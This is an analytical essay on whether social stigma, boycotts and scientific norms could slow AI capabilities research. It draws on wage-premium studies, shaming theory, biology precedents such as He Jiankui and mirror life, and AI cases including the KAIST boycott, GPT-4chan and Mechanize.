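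When Frank asked Cornell students to choose between writing advertisements for Camel cigarettes and for the American Cancer Society, almost nine in ten preferred the charity. On average, they wanted about $24,000 a year more to write the cigarette ads instead, a large sum for a new graduate in the 1990s. People may well ask for more in a survey than they would accept from a real employer, but Frank also found the pattern in actual wages. In a large sample of graduates, rough measures of how morally satisfying a job was explained more of the differences in pay than education and experience did. *The price of morals*, a study of business economists, also found higher average pay in the less morally satisfying sectors.

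Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of various industries and compared the ratings with wages. After adjusting for factors such as age, experience and managerial duties, an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 percent more, depending on who had chosen and rated the industries. Other differences between industries could still explain some of that gap.

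To rule those out, Schneider and colleagues created a labour market in the laboratory. Some students competed for jobs giving honest advice, and others for jobs giving dishonest advice, which was likely to cost a client money and reduce a donation for children's malaria treatment. The honest job paid around 3 Swiss francs, and the dishonest job averaged 2.58 francs more. The gap grew as students gained experience. The researchers had already tested which students would lie for money at someone else's expense. In any given round, 91 percent of the students who would lie were willing to give the harmful advice at some wage, against 62 percent of the rest.

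This supports the worry that stigma drives out scrupulous people first. In a second experiment, the computer would fill the harmful job if a student refused it, so refusing did no good, while a student who accepted could pay to reduce the damage. Scrupulous students still tended to avoid the job. Surprisingly, the people who took it paid to limit the damage more often than people in a comparable beneficial job paid to do extra good. Stigma may therefore leave a workforce that is less principled on average but not indifferent to harm.

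The premium also seems to rise with public hostility. Novak and Bilinski (2014), in *Social Stigma and Executive Remuneration*, found that American executives in alcohol, gambling and tobacco earned $331,300 a year more in 1982–84 dollars (a little over $1 million today) than executives in other industries. The gap was widest in tobacco, and it was larger after big legal settlements and in states that spent more on discouraging smoking. These executives also held fewer seats on other companies' boards, which suggests that some of their peers avoided them. Measures of skill, risk and job security didn't explain the higher pay.

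Frontier companies can afford premiums of this size. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though a Meta executive replied that he was exaggerating how common such offers were. Competition for scarce talent is probably enough to explain these sums, so they aren't evidence that AI already carries a stigma. But a stigma would have to outweigh pay on this scale to deter researchers.

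Suppose a researcher could earn $400,000 in cybersecurity or $1 million at a frontier company. The highest Swiss estimate implies that an industry two standard deviations more immoral than cybersecurity would have to pay her about 32 percent more (1.148² ≈ 1.32), or $527,000. The frontier company already offers almost twice that. If salaries are a third of the cost of training models, as in the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, raising everyone's salary by 15 percent would add only 5 percent to that cost.

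However, market premiums reflect what it takes to hire the last worker an employer needs. A cigarette company can usually avoid people who hate tobacco and hire someone who doesn't mind. A frontier company that wants one of the few hundred best researchers in the world has less choice, and if that researcher objects strongly, an ordinary premium may not be enough. Wealth could also make staff easier to shame. Someone who has already made $10 million can leave without hardship, and another million may matter less to her than what her friends think.

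### Why exclusion can entrench people

Money is only part of what keeps people in condemned jobs. Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner argued in *"How Can You Do It?"* (1999) that people in "dirty work", meaning occupations that others find physically, socially or morally tainted, often think well of themselves because outsiders look down on them together. Shared hostility draws the group closer, and the group then supplies its members with reasons to be proud. Ashforth and Kreiner describe three main ways of doing this:

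- Reframing gives the work a better meaning, as when a debt collector says that he teaches people responsibility.
- Recalibrating changes the standard, so that a small good counts for more than a large unpleasant part of the job.
- Refocusing moves attention to something untainted, such as the pay or the technical skill.

Members of the group also dismiss their critics as ignorant or hypocritical and spend more time with people who approve of them. AI researchers can defend their work unusually easily, by talking about future cures, the beauty of the mathematics or the danger of letting a worse company win. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, publicly defended that goal when critics condemned it. Ashforth and Kreiner add that high occupational prestige helps protect people from disapproval, and few occupations have had more prestige lately than AI research.

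These studies rely mostly on interviews and descriptions of particular occupations, which show how people justify staying better than they show how many left. The pay studies suggest that these justifications don't remove all the shame, since tobacco executives who felt none should not need extra money. Kempner's results are also mixed, because the proud researchers she studied still removed words from their applications.

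In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite distinguishes two kinds of shaming to explain when disapproval reforms people and when it makes them worse. Reintegrative shaming firmly condemns the act but treats the person as a worthwhile member of the community, and it ends with forgiveness. Stigmatising shaming condemns the person and has no agreed end. Braithwaite argues that stigmatising shaming makes people more likely to offend again because it drives them towards other outcasts, who will respect them for what they did.

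He and Toni Makkai tested the idea on Australian nursing homes, which, like AI companies, are run by professionals. Two years later, compliance with the regulations had improved in homes whose inspectors expressed disapproval respectfully and worsened in homes whose inspectors stigmatised the staff. The inspectors weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the homes might have contributed.

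In a stronger test in Canberra in the late 1990s, researchers randomly sent offenders either to court or to a conference with their victims and families that aimed at reintegrative shaming. Young violent offenders who went to a conference committed about 38 fewer offences a year per 100 people than those who went to court. Drink-drivers did slightly worse after a conference, and young property offenders did about the same. Shaming alone may not explain the result for violent offenders, because meeting a victim and avoiding a court hearing might each have helped.

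Miller's proposal mixes the two kinds of shaming in Braithwaite's theory. It stigmatises AI researchers by calling them evil, but it would welcome back anyone who quits and joins the opposition, which asks a lot of them. Critics could first ask for something smaller, such as moving to another project or publicly supporting a pause, and treat researchers better in return. The Brown experiment gives some support for this approach, since low givers gave more after a few votes against them but stopped giving when the group threw them out. If sanctions fall equally on everyone at a company, including its safety staff, nobody there has a reason to take a smaller step.

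The comparison with crime is limited because Braithwaite's method works by appealing to a standard the offender shares. Most burglars know that burglary is wrong, but a researcher who thinks her work will save lives sees nothing to repent of, even when her critics express their disapproval respectfully.

### Would AI researchers refuse to do work they think wrong?

Researchers object strongly to some uses of AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 524 people in 2019 who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Respondents said they would be more likely to avoid a project or complain about it than to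 resign if their own employer took on work they opposed.

This makes it plausible that many researchers would refuse work that their field regarded as clearly wrong, but most of them regard making training more efficient as ordinary good research. Critics would have to persuade them that improving a training method is wrong in the way that building a weapon is before they would refuse to do it.

Doteveryone, a British think tank, asked about actual behaviour in its *People, Power and Technology* survey of about 1,000 British technology workers, also in 2019. Twenty-eight percent of the workers, and 59 percent of those who worked on AI, had seen their employers make decisions about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. Of the workers who had seen such decisions, 18 percent said they had left their company as a result. That is about 5 percent of the whole sample, the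 same as the share of Kempner's scientists who changed jobs or country. People who leave one technology company usually join another, so these departures may have removed few people from the industry.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the pay that followed it. For *It's about power*, David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Some of them doubted whether their industry should exist. Their own insecurity, including worries about money and immigration status, often stopped them from acting, as did the incentives inside their companies. Frontier researchers seldom lack money, but many are immigrants. Someone on the main American visa for skilled workers generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. If a researcher in that position already has doubts, a job offer from an employer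 that can sponsor a visa might achieve more than further condemnation.

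## When have scientists closed off a line of research?

Sanctions on AI researchers would be much stronger if researchers in the field came to think it was wrong to make training more efficient. Biologists have changed their minds about parts of their own field in this way. They paused some genetic engineering in 1974, agreed not to make gene-edited babies, and since 2024 have largely turned against building mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror-image molecules. One scientist broke the agreement on gene-edited babies in 2018, and a few start-ups now want to end it.

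### Early rules for genetic engineering

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The following year the NIH turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded.

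Complying with the pause was fairly easy because it lasted only about eight months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who stopped would help write the rules for starting again. They also gave up very little money. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. AI researchers would have to give up far more if they abandoned capabilities research for good.

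In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules by putting recombinant genes into the bone marrow cells of two patients without his university's approval. The patients, one in Jerusalem and one in Naples, had a severe inherited anaemia, and the treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed them. The NIH penalised Cline by withdrawing some of his grants. He also resigned as head of his division but remained a professor.

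Other researchers went on developing gene therapy, and an approved trial treated its first patient in 1990. Cline was penalised for skipping the review, so his colleagues could support the penalty and still hope the field would succeed. Critics of capabilities research object to its aim, so they can't offer researchers an approved way to pursue it.

### The norm against gene-edited babies

Unlike Cline's experiment on his patients, heritable editing alters sperm, eggs or embryos, so later generations can inherit the change. It became feasible after 2012, when scientists turned CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

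Some countries had rules on editing human embryos before the gene-editing tool CRISPR existed. China's health ministry banned editing embryos for reproduction in 2003 but allowed it for other purposes, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to try heritable editing in patients before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. Around the same time, the US Congress began including a clause in its yearly spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial with edited embryos.

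Scientists' opposition to heritable gene editing was less firm than it looked. In 2017 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight. He Jiankui, a young Chinese biophysicist, cited their report to support his own plans.

### The punishment of He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison* describes a fast and widespread backlash in China and abroad. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a letter that called the experiment crazy. David Baltimore, the American biologist who chaired the conference where He Jiankui presented the experiment,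 called it irresponsible and a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for illegally editing embryos for reproduction. Three edited babies had been born by then, according to CGTN's *Chinese researcher gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene editing* (2019). He Jiankui and his collaborators had also forged ethics documents, Reuters reported, and two of the collaborators received lighter sentences. The penalties also included a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019).

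All of this came too late to protect the children. Several American scientists knew about the plan in advance, including Matthew Porteus at Stanford and Mark DeWitt at Berkeley, who both said they had advised against it. None of them spoke out publicly. Colleagues can enforce a norm only if someone reports the person about to break it, and these scientists had no obvious authority to report the plan to.

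The ban didn't end his career, either. He had been released by April 2022, according to Makowski's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*. Later that year he opened a laboratory in Beijing to work on treatments for muscular dystrophy, and in 2023 he proposed new embryo experiments aimed at Alzheimer's disease. By mid-2025 he was planning to continue editing embryos at a new laboratory in Austin, Texas, according to an article in Jewish World Review. The United States doesn't forbid privately funded laboratory work of this kind, so with a rich backer he could legally resume much of the research for which he lost his post in China.

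The punishment may have had more effect on other people. Nobody else is known to have produced a gene-edited baby. A 2026 newspaper column, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes scientists who privately want looser rules but are too timid to say so. The columnist thinks they have He Jiankui's fate in mind. This chills speech as well as experiments, and it makes the scientific consensus look firmer than it is because some dissenters keep quiet.

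### The embryo-editing companies

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including some of CRISPR's inventors, asked governments to declare publicly that they would not allow heritable editing in patients. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reports that the group wanted about five years for discussion. That period ended in 2024 without the worldwide commitment they had asked for, and companies began announcing plans for heritable editing in 2025.

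| Company | Plans | Latest news |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Genetic enhancement, with intelligence a main selling point; considered trials of gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras | Ceased operations in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | Preventing inherited diseases | Shut down by March 2026 |
| Preventive | Finding out whether newer editing tools are safe enough to correct serious disorders; considered working in the United Arab Emirates | Active in April 2026 |
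| Origin Genomics | Successor to Manhattan Genomics, with one of the same founders | Testing its methods on cells in New York in September 2026 |

Most of these details come from Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), and the last from Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. The reasons given for the two closures were money and internal conflict rather than stigma, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. Disapproval may have made the money harder to raise, but Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, announced publicly that he had invested in Preventive.

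Respected scientists have also advised or joined these companies. Preventive's advisers include one of the inventors of prime editing, a newer and more precise gene-editing technique, and Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University. Manhattan Genomics had recruited a prominent fertility doctor and two biologists from a large primate research centre, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. These scientists would have had good reason to stay away if joining meant exclusion from the profession.

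Lucas Harrington, who co-founded Preventive, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that the field had been "burying our head in the sand". Supporters of embryo editing point to couples who can't avoid passing on a disease by choosing among IVF embryos. People at risk of passing on a disease can usually have several embryos made and choose a healthy one. But if one parent carries two copies of a gene that causes disease even in a single copy, every embryo will inherit it. Editing might be the couple's only way to have a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them.

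Few couples are in this position. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could benefit, whereas American clinics produced about 96,000 IVF babies in 2023. Sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, may have thousands of eligible couples, but they are unlikely to attract Californian investors. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry told potential backers that heritable editing was "only for enhancement", and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies.

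The norm's strength is hard to judge because scientists gave up a treatment that hardly anyone needed and that wasn't ready. If editing could reliably raise a child's intelligence, clinics would have a mass market and the norm would come under much more pressure, closer to what a norm against capabilities research would face immediately. Experts doubt that editing can reliably raise intelligence, because many genes and the environment shape it together.

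### Does the norm still hold?

The rule against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo still has strong backing. The organisers of the 2023 international summit said scientists had not yet shown heritable editing to be safe or effective. In 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. The centre campaigns against heritable editing, but it is right that industry support matters. Companies that treat existing patients have a selfish reason to defend the norm, because they could lose public trust if someone else's experiment on babies went wrong.

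South African officials have also retreated from a more permissive position. The country's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). A national meeting in October 2026 began a wider consultation. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), published the same month, covers an article in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argue for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight.

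American companies face two legal obstacles. One is the clause in the spending bills, which Congress has to renew every year. Manhattan Genomics was lobbying to revise it, and Cathy Tie, who founded Origin Genomics, has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way round it, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. These laws give some patients access to unapproved treatments. The other obstacle is private: the Broad Institute, a research centre that holds important gene-editing patents, forbids heritable uses in its licences. This gives one organisation a veto over much of the commercial work, at least where its patents apply. An improved AI training method seldom has such an owner, and companies that keep their methods secret don't need anyone's licence.

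The norm has weakened more in the laboratory. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with what Zimmer (2026) called unprecedented accuracy. The researchers did not intend the embryos for pregnancy and said that medical use remained premature. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, says that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Komor says that if other scientists accept the work, it will lead to much more of it. Egli disagrees, because his experiments also showed toxic effects that could not be justified without a medical need.

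The agreement Komor describes was never universal. Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University had been editing embryos for years, and groups in China had been using base editing, the technique Egli used, since 2017. A lack of federal money hadn't stopped the work either. Congress has refused for three decades, with narrow exceptions, to fund research that creates or destroys embryos, and Egli's team got its money instead from an institute in Prague, a New York foundation, a Korean fund and the company Genomic Prediction.

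So the norm against gene-edited babies has prevented births far better than it has prevented discoveries. Since 2018 scientists have found more precise editing tools and learned more about how embryos respond to them, often through lawful research on other cells. People who want to stop gene-edited babies can tolerate this for a while because the harm comes only with a pregnancy, but people who want to slow algorithmic progress can't, because they are trying to prevent discovery itself.

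### Mirror life

The campaign against mirror life tries to stop the research itself. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make today, would have every such molecule reversed.

Other organisms might have no defence against mirror bacteria. Immune systems work largely by recognising the shapes of molecules, and might respond poorly to reversed ones. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise mirror bacteria either. A mirror bacterium that escaped could therefore spread through people, animals and crops, and no one would know how to remove it from the environment.

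*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) set out this warning. Two of the 38 signatories, writing in Think Global Health, say that the group included two Nobel laureates and that mirror organisms could be 10 to 30 years away. Some signatories had spent years working towards mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and the paper's first author, gave up trying to build a mirror cell after studying the risks.

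According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, synthetic biologists lost their enthusiasm for mirror microbes as they discussed the idea with scientists in other fields, who knew more about how microbes live and spread. At least one researcher gave up the work without being shamed into it. Byrnes recommends this kind of patient explanation for AI. But it worked here on people who had little to lose, since they could use most of their skills on ordinary cells and on mirror molecules that can't reproduce.

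Funders then backed away from mirror life. In 2019 the NSF had awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells, together worth nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support must avoid making it easier. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, formed to deal with the danger, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost of creating mirror life at $500 million to $1 billion. The NSF grants were less than 1 percent of the lower figure, so a project would need a very large backer, and a few refusals could do a lot to stop it.

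### What the meetings and official bodies have done

The Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies have all held meetings about mirror life. The proceedings of the National Academies workshop, published in 2026, cover the science, the risks and the benefits, as well as possible rules for the steps towards a self-sufficient mirror bacterium. Smith's group had asked for the workshop, so it is weaker evidence of independent concern, although it also included people who study useful mirror molecules.

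In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), advised the United States to start on laws and treaties now because they take so long. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* lists a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the sale of long stretches of mirror DNA as ideas under consideration. So far, restraint depends mainly on scientists agreeing not to do the work and funders refusing to pay for it.

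Some scientists dispute the warning about mirror bacteria. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks there is only weak evidence that they could evade immune systems, because some short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in animals. He also expects several existing antibiotics to work against them, and thinks ordinary drug-resistant microbes are a greater danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, other researchers accept that there may be a risk but doubt that it is wise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that the technology is possible.

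Experiments can partly answer Perrin's objection. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants to scientists who will measure how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work, without making anything close to a mirror bacterium. If the danger turned out to be small, scientists could change their minds and would have lost very little. Most researchers on both sides also agree that a mirror bacterium would have few uses beyond those of mirror molecules.

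Scientists disagree about how far short of creating a dangerous mirror organism research should stop. The most contested case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Some researchers want to use it to make drugs. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company develops mirror proteins, favours a limit well short of the organism, because he argues that if the limit were just short of it, even a small breach could put the world at risk.

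### What made restraint possible

Biologists found it easier to stop a line of research when several conditions held. These cases can't show that any one condition is essential, partly because scientists agreed to some restraint in all of them, but they do show where AI is different.

- **Early timing.** Berg's group acted before there was an industry to oppose them, and the mirror-life warning came at least a decade before anyone could build the organism. Companies already sell AI to the public, and thousands of researchers have built careers on improving it.
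- **Small commercial value.** Giving up mirror bacteria costs drug companies almost nothing, because they can keep the mirror molecules. A method that halves the compute needed for training could save a frontier company a fortune, so its owners have every reason to resist.
- **Few capable laboratories.** A project that needs half a billion dollars and rare skills is easy to notice and hard to replace. Few companies can train a frontier model, which helps, but a small group can invent a method that all of them later use.
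- **Agreement among the experts themselves.** Adamala and her colleagues could speak against mirror life with authority because they had wanted to build it. Many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but most of those in Grace's survey thought it unlikely.
- **A clear line.** Doctors know whether they have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. AI researchers could draw a similar line around autonomous weapons, as supporters of a 2018 boycott of the South Korean university KAIST tried to do, but no single step separates dangerous improvements in training from harmless ones.
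- **Law behind the norm.** Chinese courts could imprison He Jiankui, and the FDA can't consider an American company's trial. The superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar proposed would put prison terms behind a similar norm in AI, but it isn't law.

Mirror life shows that scientists can hold back for a time without a law if they have little to gain from going ahead. Heritable editing suggests that law matters more once investors take an interest. Making AI training more efficient is already profitable and almost entirely legal, so its critics would need to create most of these conditions themselves. They might do better to choose a narrower target that nobody yet profits from, such as a particular design that most AI researchers agree would be too dangerous to build. Such a norm could stop researchers from building one kind of system, but they would remain free to make all the others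 cheaper to train.

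## What happened when AI work was boycotted or condemned?

In 2018, more than 50 AI researchers tried to enforce a narrow norm by threatening to boycott a Korean university over autonomous weapons. The university gave them the promise they wanted within hours. Later campaigns had broader or vaguer aims. In 2022 hundreds of researchers condemned a chatbot trained on an abusive forum, in 2025 critics attacked a start-up that aims to automate all work, and in 2026 mathematicians began publicly refusing to work for AI companies. None of the four campaigns is known to have ended a line of research.

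### The threat to boycott KAIST

In February 2018, KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The *Korea Times* reported that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, such as an AI-based missile, uncrewed submarines and armed quadcopters.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, and so did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups. According to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Walsh waited two weeks, apparently without an answer, and then proposed a boycott. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the boycott letter, said he normally has misgivings about boycotts. He thought this one was appropriate because AI researchers had already shown that they broadly agreed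 about autonomous weapons when thousands of them called for a ban in 2015.

Researchers working in 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best known in the field, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until the president assured them that its new centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". None of them worked in South Korea, so they gave up little by signing.

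KAIST had 60 professors working on AI. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with the weapons centre but would still have lost foreign collaborators. Crowder (2018) reported that Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university because of one laboratory. The threat was unfair to the other professors, but it had force because it targeted the whole university. A university that wants to be known around the world needs foreign academics, while a centre funded by an arms company can probably manage without them.

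KAIST replied within hours of the announcement on 4 April. Its president, Shin Sung-chul, said the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity", according to Taipei Times (2018). He said the centre would work on command systems, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, aircraft training, and tracking and recognising objects. Walsh said KAIST had made two significant concessions by promising not to develop autonomous weapons and to keep meaningful human control. But he wondered how anyone could control a submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate.

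Walsh consulted the other signatories, and by 9 April they had called off the boycott. They agreed to visit KAIST, host its researchers and work with them again, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

KAIST does not seem to have cancelled anything. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the university said it would continue both its work with Hanwha and its defence research. But it changed how it presented the partnership, taking news of the opening ceremony off its website and describing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm". Kempner's scientists similarly reworded their grant applications.

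The promise was also hard to check, because nobody arranged inspections. The same object-tracking software can help a human operator follow a target or help a weapon choose one, so KAIST could keep its word and still develop much of what an autonomous weapon needs. According to the headline of Hsu's article, the boycott threat ended the project, but the article describes only the president's assurance. Russell called the assurance the best outcome the signatories could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself", and many of them wanted to monitor KAIST's work.

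The partnership has since grown. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems agreed to support AI research at KAIST for three years and to favour its AI students for internships and jobs, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In July 2025 KAIST joined more than ten universities and companies in another agreement with Hanwha, this time explicitly about defence. The first project is an AI model for air defence that would analyse threats and help commanders select weapons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*. The project doesn't clearly break the 2018 promise, because a commander who makes the final choice is still in control, but it shows how much military AI research the promise allowed.

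The boycott threat may have prevented something worse, but KAIST denied ever intending to build autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped a plan to do so. Other universities may also have become more cautious about such contracts. Bengio thought boycotts were worth attempting even if they sometimes failed, mainly because they teach governments and organisations about the moral side of AI. It is reasonable to hope they do, but this would be hard to test.

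### The letter against GPT-4chan

Unlike the KAIST signatories, who acted before the centre had produced any weapon, GPT-4chan's critics heard about the experiment only after it was over. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning expert with a YouTube channel, built GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, an open-source language model, on 134.5 million posts written over three and a half years on a 4chan discussion board notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that Kilcher then had ten bots post on the same board without telling its users. In two 24-hour periods the bots wrote 30,000 messages, about a tenth of everything posted there.

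Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, complained on 6 June that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent. Hugging Face restricted access the next day and soon removed the model, which had been downloaded more than 1,000 times. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment with the bots "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that his company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it.

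Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, organised an open letter condemning what Kilcher had done. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including some from staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. Walsh and Bengio signed this letter too. The signatories accepted that there can be reasonable grounds for training a model on abusive text, such as detecting abuse, but objected that Kilcher had no such purpose and had posted the results deceptively. They wrote that his actions "deserve censure".

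The signatories didn't ask him to do anything. By then the bots had stopped posting and Hugging Face was dealing with the download page, so little was left to ask for except an apology. The signatories also regretted that AI researchers had no shared norms for releasing models, and the letter makes more sense as an attempt to create them. If the letter worked, it did so by influencing others who might have tried something similar.

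Kilcher was unrepentant. He called the experiment a prank and repeatedly asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete example of harm. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, answered that the bots had amplified the forum's opinions and could conceivably have pushed someone over the edge. Kilcher also pointed out that the model had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. He admitted that this might reflect a weakness in the test, and Delangue, who had taken down the model, agreed that it was an interesting finding about the test's limits.

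The letter against Kilcher had six times as many signatures as the KAIST letter, but he had much less reason to care. He had his own audience, which a scandal was more likely to enlarge than shrink, and a job as chief technology officer of the company DeepJudge. A doctoral student who needed references from the signatories would have been far more vulnerable. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the letter as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher.

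Hugging Face could act because it controlled the model's download page, but it had no control over the copies that more than 1,000 people already had, or over Kilcher's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with enough computing power could also have repeated the training, since GPT-J was public. A better training method would be even harder to withdraw than a model.

GPT-4chan contributed nothing to algorithmic progress, because Kilcher used ordinary methods on unusual data. The signatories gave up nothing by condemning the experiment, since hardly any of them would have wanted to run it.

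### The launch of Mechanize

The Mechanize founders' work was much closer to capabilities research, and they came from a community that was likely to object. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022 and later worked with Ho on the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. In April 2025 he announced Mechanize, a company that would "enable the full automation of the economy". Two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined him. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company's website measured its potential market by adding up what people earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

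Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor and told him that his company was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". Many companies were already trying to automate office work, but she was angry at him because he had spent years at a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, and people worried about AI had treated him as an ally.

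Epoch drew some of the criticism. One person on X wrote that the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier AI work. The suspicion is understandable, because a careful study of what makes AI improve is useful both to regulators and to companies deciding what to build next. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) also describes fears for Epoch's reputation, and mentions an Epoch director who sarcastically welcomed the news as a birthday present. The people who stayed at Epoch therefore bore some of the criticism for a decision made by departing colleagues. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, since Epoch still publishes estimates that other researchers use, but nobody has measured how many funders or readers it lost.

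Besiroglu answered the complaint about jobs in an interview with the technology site TechCrunch. He argued that wages would rise because people would be worth more in roles that AI couldn't perform. This is hard to reconcile with the company's plan to automate everything, which would leave no such roles. He also argued that, even if everything were automated, people would still receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare. Those who own property or shares might do well, but everyone else would depend on governments to tax the new wealth and distribute some of it.

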